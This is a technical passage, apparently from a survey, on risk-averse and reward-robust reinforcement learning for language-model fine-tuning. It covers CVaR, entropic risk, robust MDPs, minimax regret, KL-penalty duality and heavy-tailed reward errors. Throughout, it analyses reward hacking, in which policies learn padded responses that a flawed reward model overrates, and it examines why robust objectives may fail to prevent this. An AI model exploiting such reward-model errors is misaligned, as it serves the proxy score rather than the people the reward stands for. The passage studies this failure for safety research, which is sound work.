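The first column of the table is the same for every risk measure because the adversary can change how likely the outcomes are but not their rewards. Suppose the outcome scored 5 consists of padded responses that a reward model overrates, and their true reward is −20. The policy's true mean is then −16.5. No reweighting of −10, 0 and 5 can average less than −10, so even the most pessimistic coherent measure overestimates the true mean.

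Risk aversion can also make the problem worse. A second policy that always writes padded responses gets a learned reward of 5 every time. Because this reward never varies, the policy scores 5 under each of these measures and beats the first policy, although its true return is always −20. A risk-averse agent avoids scattered errors because they add spread, but a systematic error may add none. This would be different if the measures reweighted candidate reward functions instead of returns.

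### Risk over the whole return, or at every step

In problems with many steps, one can apply a risk measure once to the whole return (static risk) or at every step to the next reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows (nested risk). The two give the same result for the mean, because an average of averages is the overall average. CVaR lacks this property, called the tower property, so its static and nested versions can give different results.

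Suppose each of two steps independently gives a reward of −10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The return is −20 with probability 0.01, −10 with probability 0.18 and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR at 10 per cent is −11. Nested CVaR assigns −10 to each step, for a total of −20. If the agent learned both rewards at once, nested CVaR would also be −11, even though the return would have the same distribution. Nested risk therefore depends on when information arrives, which makes it hard to interpret.

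Nested CVaR can also be a poor stand-in for static risk. Petrik reports results for five test problems in which the aim was a high EVaR of the whole return. In all five, policies trained on nested CVaR did worse than policies that ignored risk.

A drawback of static risk measures is that the best action can depend on rewards already received. Suppose an agent first receives −10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. In both cases it then reaches the same state, where it can take a certain 1 or a gamble that pays 8 or −4 with equal chance. If it gambles only after the loss, the worst tenth of its runs end at −2 or −14 equally often, so CVaR at 10 per cent, the average over that tenth, is −8. If it always gambles, never gambles or gambles only when there was no loss, CVaR is −9. A policy based only on the current state therefore can't be optimal here.

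The threshold formula shows why. With z = 0, an agent that has already lost 10 will fall short whatever it does, so it should take the gamble, which has the higher mean. An agent that has lost nothing can avoid any shortfall by taking the certain 1.

The standard remedy is to include the reward accumulated so far in the state. For a fixed z, the agent can then work backwards from the last step to minimise the expected shortfall, and an outer search finds the best z. The drawback is that the state gains a continuous variable, even when the original problem has only a few states.

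With the entropic risk, the agent doesn't need to remember how much it has already earned. Earning c multiplies the average of exp(−X/β) by exp(−c/β) for every option, so their ranking stays the same. Liang and Luo (2024), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, trace this to what economists call the independence property. Under this property, if one distribution is preferred to another, mixing both with the same third distribution cannot reverse the preference. With discounting, the best policy may change over time, because later rewards and their spread count for less. Petrik notes that the agent therefore becomes closer to risk-neutral as time passes.

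Grand-Clément explains that, under fairly general conditions, the entropic risk is the only measure that depends solely on the distribution of the return and also permits this step-by-step reasoning. It includes the mean and the worst case as its two limits, and these are the only coherent measures with both properties. Choosing a risk measure therefore involves a tradeoff: CVaR over the whole return requires memory, nested CVaR depends on timing, and the entropic risk depends on units.

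### A correction to dynamic programming for CVaR

For several years researchers thought they had a neater way to optimise static CVaR. Instead of the reward so far, it adds a risk level between 0 and 1 to the state. The method starts from a correct identity for a fixed policy. Let p(s) be the probability of reaching state s and ζ(s) its reweighted probability. Then CVaR at level α is the minimum over ζ of

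Σ ζ(s) · CVaR of the return from s, taken at level αζ(s)/p(s).

The adversary first uses part of its allowance to make bad states more likely, then carries the rest forward as a new risk level. In 2015, Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone used this in an algorithm for finding the best policy, which chooses the best action separately for each state and risk level. Many later papers built on it.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the algorithm can give the wrong answer however finely one divides the risk levels. In the paper's counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, it can choose a guaranteed reward of 0 or a gamble that yields a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it always gets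 10.

With the certain 0, the worst half of the runs return 0, so CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half contains all the runs that return −50 and some that return 10, so CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm computes 4.

The error arises because the algorithm lets the agent choose its action after seeing the adversary's weights. In the real problem, the agent commits to a policy first and the adversary then picks the worst weights for it. If the adversary puts all the weight on the first state, the agent chooses the gamble, which has a mean of 40. If the adversary puts only 0.4 there, the agent chooses the certain 0. The lowest value the adversary can force this way is 4, with a weight of 0.6 on the first state, but no single policy guarantees 4 against every weighting.

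The identity still holds for evaluating a fixed policy, and the older method that tracks accumulated reward is unaffected. An analogous published method for EVaR fails even for evaluation. For VaR, a corrected version also works for optimisation, because its formula takes a maximum over the weights, and two maxima can be swapped without changing the result. Hau and colleagues point out that the flawed CVaR method had already been used in motion planning for automated vehicles.

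### Risk aversion as doubt about the transitions

In a Markov decision process (MDP), reweighting whole runs amounts to changing the transition probabilities during those runs. This links risk-averse RL to robust MDPs, in which an adversary picks the worst transition probabilities from an uncertainty set. The link differs between static and nested risk.

For static CVaR, Grand-Clément shows that a fixed policy's value equals its worst expected return when an adversary may alter the transition probabilities, subject to a limit on each complete run. The product of the ratios of altered to original probabilities along the run may not exceed 1/α. The adversary can therefore use its allowance early or save it for later, and its choices may depend on the whole history. This makes the set of allowed transition probabilities non-rectangular, meaning that a choice in one state restricts the choices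 in others, and problems with such sets are generally hard to solve.

Nested CVaR lets the adversary change the probabilities up to the full limit at every step. This makes the uncertainty set rectangular, so ordinary step-by-step methods apply. In the example with two possible losses, static CVaR at 10 per cent lets the adversary raise the probability of losing twice from 0.01 to 0.1, while nested CVaR lets it raise that probability to 1, so its value is much lower.

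Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, prove an equivalence that also covers the search for the best policy. Their risk-sensitive agent solves

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · ρ(V(S′)) },

where ρ measures the risk in the next state S′. It need not be positively homogeneous, so the entropic risk qualifies. Their soft-robust agent solves

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over q of (E_q[V(S′)] + D(q, P)) },

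where P is the original transition distribution and D is the price of departing from it. The two problems have the same values and the same best policies if D is the convex conjugate of the risk measure, which is the price that appears in its dual form. For the entropic risk, D is β times the KL divergence. A hard uncertainty set is the special case in which the price is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. When a policy chooses actions at random, Zhang and colleagues take an ordinary average over the actions and apply the risk measure only to the transition. In the older nested formulation the uncertainty set can depend on the policy, but here the price does not.

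Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, study a game in which nature responds to each action by choosing the distribution of a random disturbance. They identify conditions under which solving this game is equivalent to minimising a coherent risk measure of the total cost. The state and the disturbance must be real numbers, and larger disturbances must push the state, and with it the cost, in one direction. The set of distributions must also contain a most spread-out member, in a precise sense, along with every rearrangement of it. The worst-case distribution at each step then doesn't depend on the state or action, so the game reduces to an ordinary MDP with a more pessimistic disturbance.

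One of Bäuerle and Glauner's applications is a wind turbine with a battery, whose owner must announce in advance how much energy to deliver. The distribution of the wind is uncertain, while the price of energy and the penalty for a shortfall are fixed. If one candidate distribution gives the lowest probability of exceeding each level of output, the owner can plan for that one. Bäuerle and Glauner treat the cost function as known because, they argue, it does not need to be estimated in many applications. This justification does not carry over to a reward model for language, which is estimated from data.

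These equivalences show that caution about random outcomes can also protect against errors in the estimated transition probabilities. The reward function is the same on both sides of each equivalence, so protecting against errors in the reward requires an uncertainty set over rewards.

When a language model writes a single response, the transitions are deterministic, so a risk measure can't even protect against misjudged transitions, because reweighting can't give probability to an outcome that originally had none. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, the risk term therefore reduces to the ordinary value of the next state, and the agent behaves as if it were risk-neutral. A risk measure of the whole return can still change training, but it then guards only against an unlucky prompt or sample.

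### Estimating risk from return distributions

Distributional algorithms that learn quantiles of the return make CVaR easy to estimate. With 200 equally likely quantiles, CVaR at 10 per cent is the average of the lowest 20. An agent can compute this for each action and choose the action with the highest value, but doing so in every state does not in general optimise the CVaR of the whole return. In the example with the gamble, such an agent would compare 1 with −4 in the second state, always take the certain 1, and end up with −9 instead of −8.

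Achab and Neu build the risk measure into the update. For each state and action, their method stores the average of the worst α fraction of returns and the average of the rest. After each distributional Bellman update, it reduces the resulting distribution to these two averages. For the returns of −10, 0 and 5, with α at 10 per cent, the averages are −5 and 4.44. Weighting them by 0.1 and 0.9 gives the mean return of 3.5, so the method also retains the ordinary value. For a fixed policy, the updates converge at the usual rate γ.

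Because of this compression at every step, the lower number generally differs from the CVaR of the full return. With three independent chances of losing 10, each with probability 0.1, the true CVaR at 10 per cent is −12.9. Two-number updates give −12, while nested CVaR gives −30. The two-number estimate is slightly optimistic here, but much closer than the nested one.

Achab and Neu also give the two numbers a robust interpretation. In this interpretation, each state has a hidden bad version and a hidden good version, and the probabilities of moving between them are uncertain but must agree on average with the original transitions. The lower number is the worst-case value starting from the bad version, and the upper number is the best-case value starting from the good one. This holds for all deterministic policies and some random ones. The adversary again controls only the transitions. For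 control, Achab and Neu use the two numbers to choose safer or riskier actions among those with the highest mean.

For the entropic risk, Liang and Luo prove how quickly a distributional agent can learn. Their agent knows neither the transitions nor the best policy, and it explores by acting on optimistic versions of the return distributions it has estimated. Over K episodes of H steps, with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, its total regret, measured in entropic risk, grows at most like

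β(exp(H/β) − 1) · H · √(S²AK),

leaving out logarithmic factors. As β grows and the agent becomes risk-neutral, the first factor approaches H. With ten steps and β = 1, it is about 22,000 instead of 10, so strong risk aversion can make the guarantee very weak. Liang and Luo also prove a lower bound that is exponential in the number of steps, but only for agents that seek risk.

The upper bound matches that of an earlier algorithm that doesn't learn distributions. Liang and Luo's agents outperformed existing methods in experiments, but the theory shows no statistical advantage to learning the whole distribution for this purpose.

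## What does a worst-case guarantee over reward functions promise?

In a reward-robust MDP, the agent knows the transition probabilities but not the reward function. The designers draw up an uncertainty set U of reward functions that could be the true one, and the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

the minimum over r in U of J(π, r),

where J(π, r) is the expected return of π under r. This minimum is the policy's worst-case value. J still averages over ordinary chance, so the agent is cautious only about which reward function is true.

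Suppose a host can book one of two restaurants for a friend who likes exactly one of them, and the host has no idea which. A dinner is worth 1 if the friend likes the restaurant and 0 otherwise, so the candidate reward functions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the host books the first restaurant with probability x, the expected return is x under one function and 1 − x under the other. The worst-case value is the smaller of these, which is 0 if the host always books the same restaurant and reaches its maximum of 1/2 when x = 1/2.

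### Why uncertain rewards are easier than uncertain transitions

The visit frequency of a state and action is the expected number of times a policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted:

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

For example, if an agent takes an action in a state at step 0 for certain, takes it there again at step 1 with probability 0.4, and never returns, the frequency at γ = 0.5 is 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the reward there is 3, those visits add 3.6 to the expected return. Adding up all states and actions gives

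J(π, r) = Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a).

The return is therefore linear in the rewards.

The transitions constrain the frequencies through one linear equation per state: total visits to the state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Grand-Clément shows that any non-negative frequencies that satisfy these equations come from a stationary policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state. In state s, the policy takes action a with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total for all actions in s.

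This makes the robust problem much simpler. A policy that uses the whole history has the same frequencies as some stationary policy, and so the same return under every reward function. The agent therefore loses nothing by ignoring the past, though it may have to randomise, as the host does. With finitely many candidates r₁, …, r_K, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly: choose μ and a number t to maximise t, subject to the equations above and

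t ≤ Σ μ(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a) for every i.

For the host, the constraints are t ≤ x and t ≤ 1 − x, and the solution is t = 1/2.

If the set is compact and convex (contains every mixture of its members), it doesn't matter whether the agent or the adversary moves first, a property called strong duality. It fails for the host's two functions, because a host who moves second can book the right restaurant and earn 1. It holds once the set includes their mixtures, because the adversary can then choose (1/2, 1/2), under which no policy earns more than 1/2. Adding mixtures doesn't change any policy's worst-case value, because the return under a mixture is an average of the returns under its parts.

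Strong duality means a robust policy is also an ordinary optimal policy for a particular pessimistic reward function. That function may not be enough to identify the robust policy, though. For example, every policy is optimal under the reward function (1/2, 1/2), but only the even split is robust.

None of this carries over to uncertain transitions. The transition probabilities appear in the equations for the frequencies, so the adversary's choice changes which frequencies are possible, and the return is no longer linear in that choice. The general problem is NP-hard, which is why most work on robust MDPs assumes rectangular sets.

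The host would do better by learning from the first dinner which restaurant the friend likes and booking it every time after that. At γ = 0.9, this raises the expected return from 5 to 9.5. It works only if the agent sees its true rewards, which it doesn't in RLHF. It also fails if the adversary can choose (1/2, 1/2), because then the host learns nothing from the first dinner.

### One worst reward function, or one for every action

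Giving each action its lowest reward under any candidate and then running ordinary RL can be too cautious. For the host, both restaurants get 0, so every policy scores 0, including the even split. This is equivalent to allowing that the friend might dislike both restaurants, which neither candidate allows. If a third restaurant earned 0.1 under both candidates, this method would lead the host to pick it, although tossing a coin between the first two earns 0.5 on average under either candidate.

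The shortcut still gives a valid lower bound, because it covers every candidate and many other functions. It can also be enough to take the worst case separately for each state instead of each action, as the usual step-by-step method for robust MDPs does. But *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves that this method solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the intended one. With many states, that set can be far larger than the intended one.

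An example of Grand-Clément's shows what an agent can lose by assuming the worst rewards separately in each state. The rewards depend on an unknown number t between 0 and 1, and each run lasts one step. In state A, the better action gives a reward of 1 − t. In state B, the agent can take a certain 0 or an option that gives 2t − 1. An agent that always starts in B should take the 0. But if it starts in A or B equally often, it should take the other option half the time, because that option gives the most when A gives the least. The average return is then 1/4 whatever t is, while always taking the 0 guarantees only 0. An agent that assumes a separate worst t in each state misses this hedge and takes the 0.

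So the best action in B depends on how often the agent starts in A. Similarly, a language model's best response to one prompt could depend on which other prompts it will face.

Gadot and colleagues work out the worst case exactly when the set contains every reward function within a distance α of a nominal one, r₀, which is the designers' best guess. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the worst-case value is

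J(π, r₀) − α · √(Σ μ(s, a)²).

The adversary cuts rewards most where the policy goes most often, so a policy that spreads its visits loses less. Suppose a policy makes a single choice between two actions with nominal rewards of 1 and 0.9, and α is 0.5. Always taking the first action guarantees a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Taking the first action with probability 4/7 and the second otherwise guarantees an expected reward of 0.957 − 0.357 = 0.6, which is the highest guarantee possible.

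If the adversary could instead cut each reward by 0.5 separately, the two actions would be worth 0.5 and 0.4, and the agent would always take the first, as it would without robustness. In general, an equal deduction from every reward lowers every policy's value by the same amount, because visit frequencies always add up to 1/(1 − γ). Guarding against error in each reward separately therefore changes the policy only when some rewards are more uncertain than others.

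On a small problem, Gadot and colleagues trained one policy against a whole-function set and another against a set with a separate worst case in each state. They then drew 1,000 reward functions from a distribution in which errors were correlated and compared the policies' average returns over the worst 5 per cent. The whole-function policy did better, and its results depended less on the choice of α.

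### The certificate

If the true reward function is in the set, a policy's true expected return is at least its worst-case value, because that value is the minimum of the policy's expected returns over the set. This bound holds for every policy, not only the robust one, so developers could use it to check a policy they trained in some other way.

If the true reward function lies outside the set, the guarantee does not hold. Suppose the friend dislikes both restaurants. The even split then earns 0, but the computed worst-case value is still 1/2. The same problem arises with the padded responses, which have a learned reward of 5 and a true reward of −20. If every candidate reward model scores them at 5, the computed worst-case value for a policy that always pads is 5, and robust training would even favour padding because all the candidates agree on that score.

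The guarantee weakens by a bounded amount if the set narrowly misses the true reward. If some member of the set is within ε of the true reward for every state and action, the true return falls short of the certificate by at most ε/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of an error of ε at every step. For a single response, the shortfall is at most ε. But the condition must hold for every state and action, and a reward model that is accurate on nearly all the responses its developers have examined can still be wrong by 25 points on the kind that training goes on to produce.

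Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a more informative certificate. Their set contains every reward function that has a given correlation c with the learned reward on behaviour sampled from the reference policy. They measure the learned reward in standard deviations from its mean under the reference policy. If the trained policy averages m on this scale, its true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least

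c · m − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − m²)

standard deviations of the true reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average, under the reference policy, of (μ/μ_ref − 1)², so it grows quickly when the trained policy concentrates on behaviour that used to be rare.

With c = 0.8, m = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the policy reaches the same learned reward with χ² = 5, the bound is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so it no longer rules out a loss. If a policy always writes one response that had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy and has a learned reward 10 standard deviations above average, the bound is about −590, which is too low to be useful. For responses the reference policy never produces, the correlation does not constrain the reward, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low.

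In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that maximises the learned reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy. This is partly because they were optimised for worst-case return, but their average returns also held up better across a range of correlations. The guarantee depends on knowing c. Estimating c requires some measurements of the true reward, and the estimate is unreliable for behaviour that those measurements missed.

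### Weighting the worst case against the best guess

A larger set is more likely to contain the true reward, but enlarging it can only lower a policy's worst-case value. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, complain that worst-case planning can produce policies that are mediocre under every candidate, and that designers often choose the set ad hoc. It also treats the nominal reward as just another member of the set, even when it is probably close to the truth. They propose maximising

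λ · J(π, r₀) + (1 − λ) · (the worst-case value of π),

where λ is between 0 and 1. When only the rewards are uncertain, their algorithm finds the best policies for all values of λ in one pass, so the designers can look at the whole trade-off before choosing.

If the host's best guess is (1, 0), the answer is to split evenly when λ is below 1/2 and always book the first restaurant when λ is above 1/2. Larger problems offer more intermediate choices. Xu and Mannor computed the trade-off for a factory that must decide when to replace a machine whose running costs become more uncertain as it ages. The policy with the lowest nominal cost had a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most cautious policy raised the nominal cost by about 12 per cent, to 18.76, and cut the worst-case cost by about 12 per cent, to 25.68.

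Because the return is linear in the rewards, the weighted objective is also a worst-case value, but over a smaller set of rewards. Each candidate r is replaced by λr₀ + (1 − λ)r, which moves it a fraction λ of the way towards the nominal reward r₀. A higher λ therefore means trusting the nominal reward more. This is sensible when the errors are modest, but if the nominal reward was learned and overrates padding, a higher λ moves every candidate towards that mistake.

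### Using information about probabilities

An ordinary uncertainty set treats a far-fetched reward function like a plausible one. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, instead use nested sets, each of which contains the true reward function with at least a specified probability. The adversary then chooses a probability distribution over reward functions that satisfies these bounds. Return is linear in reward, so a policy's average return over a distribution of reward functions equals its return under their mean. The problem therefore reduces to an ordinary robust one in which the uncertainty set consists of the possible mean reward functions.

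Suppose the host is at least 70 per cent sure that the friend likes the first restaurant. The worst possible mean is then (0.7, 0.3), so the host should always book the first restaurant, which guarantees an average of 0.7. However, this is an average over the friend's possible tastes. If the friend actually dislikes the first restaurant, repeating the dinner there won't bring the average up to 0.7.

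Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, extended the method to sets that need not be nested and to information such as means and variances. They tested it on a machine that ages through 50 states. A repair costs about 130. Leaving it unrepaired in the last state costs 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 28. The policy based on average costs never repaired the machine, the ordinary robust policy repaired it in state 49, and the distributionally robust policy in state 50.

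The average discounted costs were 0.0018, 0.0029 and 0.0023. They are so small because almost 50 rounds of discounting at 0.8 reduce a cost of 100 or 130 to nearly zero. As expected, the policy based on averages had the lowest average cost. Yu and Xu prefer the distributionally robust policy as a compromise between a low average and a low spread.

It isn't clear why the ordinary robust policy repaired so early. By the intervals Yu and Xu describe, a repair costs at most about 139 in state 49 and 143 in state 50, and the extra step of discounting reduces the 143 to 114. Waiting should therefore have looked better even in the worst case.

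A second version of the experiment is more convincing. In it, the cost of not repairing in the last state clustered around two values, 100 and 140. The older nested-set method couldn't represent the two clusters well, and its policy repaired the machine in state 50, at an average cost of 0.0023. Yu and Xu's method used a separate interval for each cluster. Its policy didn't repair the machine there, which lowered the average cost to 0.0019.

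In both versions, the intervals came from samples of the true costs. Developers of a reward model can collect something similar by having people rate existing responses, but they have no ratings for the unusual responses that a policy may learn to write later.

### Minimax regret

A policy's regret is the gap between its return and that of the best policy under the same reward function. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) choose the policy whose largest regret over the set of candidate reward functions is smallest. If that largest regret is δ and the true reward is in the set, no other policy would have outperformed the chosen one by more than δ. Wang, Liu and Blanchet's method for fine-tuning language models builds on the same idea.

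In the restaurant example, the even split is best under both criteria. But suppose the friend either mildly likes the first restaurant (worth 1) or loves the second (worth 10). To maximise the worst-case value, the host should book the first restaurant 10 times in 11, which earns 10/11 on average in either case. To minimise the largest regret, the host should book the second 10 times in 11, which gives up 10/11 on average if the friend prefers the first but earns more than 9 if the friend prefers the second. Maximising the worst case gives up a large possible gain to protect a small one, which is the sort of caution that Regan and Boutilier want to avoid.

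For rewards learned from comparisons, regret also has the advantage that it doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt. The zero of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, so the shifted model fits the data equally well. Suppose two candidate models score two actions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we subtract 5 from the second model's scores to get (−5, −4). The second model now always gives the lower return, so maximizing the worst-case return means always choosing the second action. Minimizing the worst-case regret still means choosing each action half the time. Designers who use worst-case returns therefore need to fix the zero, as Liu and colleagues do by measuring gains from the reference policy.

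Minimax regret is harder to compute. With known transitions and a short list of candidate reward functions, it is still a linear program, because the best return under each candidate can be computed in advance. But if the set is described by bounds on each reward, the worst candidate may be at any corner of the set, and the number of corners grows exponentially with the number of rewards. Regan and Boutilier therefore start with a few candidates, find the best policy for those, search for the reward function that gives this policy the most regret, add it to the list and repeat. The exact search was practical only for small problems, but an approximate version was much faster and typically off by well under 10 per cent.

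The step-by-step method doesn't work here, because it would let the adversary choose a different reward function at each stage. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, prove that the problem is NP-hard if the policy may not randomise and the candidates may differ in their transitions as well as their rewards. They also study the case where designers prepare several policies and pick one after learning which candidate is true. In all their benchmarks, regret fell most when going from one policy to two, often to nearly zero. In the host's case, two prepared bookings would eliminate regret if the friend revealed the answer in time.

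Regan and Boutilier also used regret to decide what to ask the user. Their program asks "Is this reward at least b?" about rewards that are still uncertain and matter to either the current policy or the adversary's best alternative. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The ranges of the rewards then still added up to 68 per cent of their original total, so most of the uncertainty was about rewards that didn't affect the decision.

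Policies chosen by regret also came much closer to the true optimum during the questioning than policies chosen by worst-case value. But the simulated user always answered correctly and the initial bounds always contained the true reward, so the condition for the guarantee held throughout. Human raters make mistakes, and a wrong answer would have permanently removed the true reward from the set.

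## Does the KL penalty already protect against a wrong reward?

The KL penalty partly protects against a wrong reward. Fine-tuning with it is already a form of reward-robust RL, because the penalised objective equals a policy's worst-case value over a particular set of reward functions. But the size and shape of that set depend only on β and the reference policy, and reward models often make errors that fall outside it.

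### The adversary in the penalty

Fix a prompt, and let Δ(y) be the amount by which the learned reward overrates response y, so that the true reward is r(y) − Δ(y). A negative Δ means that the learned reward is too low. Suppose an imaginary adversary may choose any Δ that satisfies

E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1,

where E_ref is the average over responses from the reference policy. For any policy π,

E_π[Δ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · E_π[log(π_ref · exp(Δ/β)/π)] ≤ β · log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 0.

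The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the second is the adversary's limit. So the adversary can't lower the policy's expected reward by more than the KL penalty. It can lower it by exactly that much by choosing Δ = β log(π/π_ref), which just meets the limit. Therefore

the minimum over allowed Δ of E_π[r − Δ] = E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

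Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive this for problems with many steps, where the limit applies separately in each state. They use convex duality to write the convex penalty as the maximum of a family of linear functions, each of which is the average of one possible Δ. The method also works for other convex penalties. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, had already shown that maximising any concave function of the visit frequencies is equivalent to a game against an adversary who is penalised for changing the reward. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended the duality to reward shaping, in which designers add rewards to guide learning.

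If two responses each have a reference probability of 1/2, their learned rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1, then the best policy under the KL penalty gives them probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. Against this policy, the adversary lowers the first reward by log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380 and raises the second by −log(0.269/0.5) = 0.620, so both rewards become 0.620. The penalised objective has the same value, since it is the expected reward of 0.731 minus the penalty of 0.111.

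The adversary raises a reward because the limit is on an average. Underrating one response makes room to overrate another, which the policy chooses less often. The rewards end up equal because, if one response still had a higher reward after the adversary's changes, the agent could gain by choosing it more often. At the optimum the agent is indifferent, as the restaurant host was between two restaurants each worth 1/2.

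One can also start from a set of possible rewards and work out the matching penalty. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows that if the rewards in each state may be off by a Euclidean distance of at most α, the penalty is α times the length of the vector of action probabilities. Using a penalty can be much faster than searching for the worst case. On a 5 × 5 grid with uncertain rewards and transitions, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with a penalty and 54.8 seconds with a worst-case search at every step.

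The same penalty can correspond to more than one set of rewards. For the KL penalty, Derman and colleagues describe a set in which the learned reward may overrate each response by at most β log(π/π_ref), so the set changes with the policy. In the example, the second response would have to be underrated by at least 0.620, so this set excludes the learned reward itself. Brekelmans and colleagues describe a larger set that includes the learned reward and is the same for every policy.

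### Which errors the set covers

The limit allows the reward model to overrate a single response y by at most β log(1/π_ref(y)), no matter how much it underrates the others. For a response with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, this maximum is 13.8 points at β = 1 and 1.38 at β = 0.1.

This looks generous for any particular long response, which is usually far rarer than one in a million. But reward models also overrate habits that many responses share, and then the relevant probability is that of the habit. If one in a thousand reference responses is padded, the set covers overrating of padding only up to 0.69 points at β = 0.1. That is also roughly the penalty for always padding, which would raise the KL divergence by log 1,000, or 6.9. If the reward model overrates padding by a full point and the responses are otherwise equal, the best policy under the penalty pads 96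 per cent of the time. For the padded responses with a learned reward of 5 and a true reward of −20, the set would cover the error only if padding had a reference probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

Errors that average zero under the reference policy also fall outside the set, unless they are zero everywhere, because the exponential gives more weight to overestimates than to underestimates. Suppose the reward model overrates half of the reference policy's responses by one point and underrates the other half by one point. The average of exp(Δ/β) is then 1.54 at β = 1 and about 11,000 at β = 0.1, both above the limit.

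A weaker guarantee still holds outside the set. If the average of exp(Δ/β) is A, the true expected reward is at least the penalised objective minus β log A. In the example with errors of one point, the guarantee falls by 0.43 at β = 1 and by 0.93 at β = 0.1. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, include this allowance in their version of the duality as a budget ε for the adversary. The budget enlarges the set and lowers every policy's guarantee by ε, so the best policy stays the same.

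So a developer who discovers that a reward model is worse than expected has to accept a lower guarantee or change β, because the penalty doesn't adjust automatically to the reward model's quality. With the same β and reference policy, it protects against the same errors whether the reward model was trained on a thousand comparisons or a million. Some developers adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, which makes the size of the set of protected errors depend on how fast the policy moves. Hahami and colleagues point out that the coefficient that keeps the policy near the reference and the coefficient that represents doubt about the reward have different roles and need not be equal.

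Over-optimisation is therefore compatible with the duality. In the example with two responses, suppose the first has a true reward of −1 instead of 1. The average of exp(Δ/β) is then 4.19, well over the limit. The penalised objective is 0.620, but the trained policy's true expected reward is −0.731, which is worse than the reference policy's −0.5. A larger β would bring the trained policy's true expected reward closer to −0.5, but no positive β would make it better than the reference policy's, because the learned reward ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

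### Errors with heavy tails

If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, the average of exp(Δ/β) is infinite and the duality gives no guarantee at any β. A KL penalty can then fail badly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

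Suppose the reference policy has a 1/t³ chance of producing a response with a learned reward above t. A new policy could raise the chance of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred and otherwise stay the same. Those responses would contribute at least 10 to the average learned reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 would also contribute at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the extreme scores are errors and those responses are no better than usual, the average true reward does not change. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

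The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's true reward grows without limit as β shrinks to zero.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model, and searched adversarially for extreme scores. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The best sequence the search found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The KL penalty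 therefore strongly discourages such bizarre text.

Heavy tails therefore don't explain over-optimisation well in these models, but the tests covered only two reward models and the search was incomplete, so the result may not hold for others. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence fails instead, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. This fits the padding example, where the error is ruinous even though it is bounded and so can't have a heavy tail.

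It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample of theirs, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes normally distributed errors with variance 4 on responses whose quality is between −1 and 1, but none on the rest. Selecting for very high scores then picks almost entirely from the middling responses. Average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a higher score still favours the top of the middling range.)

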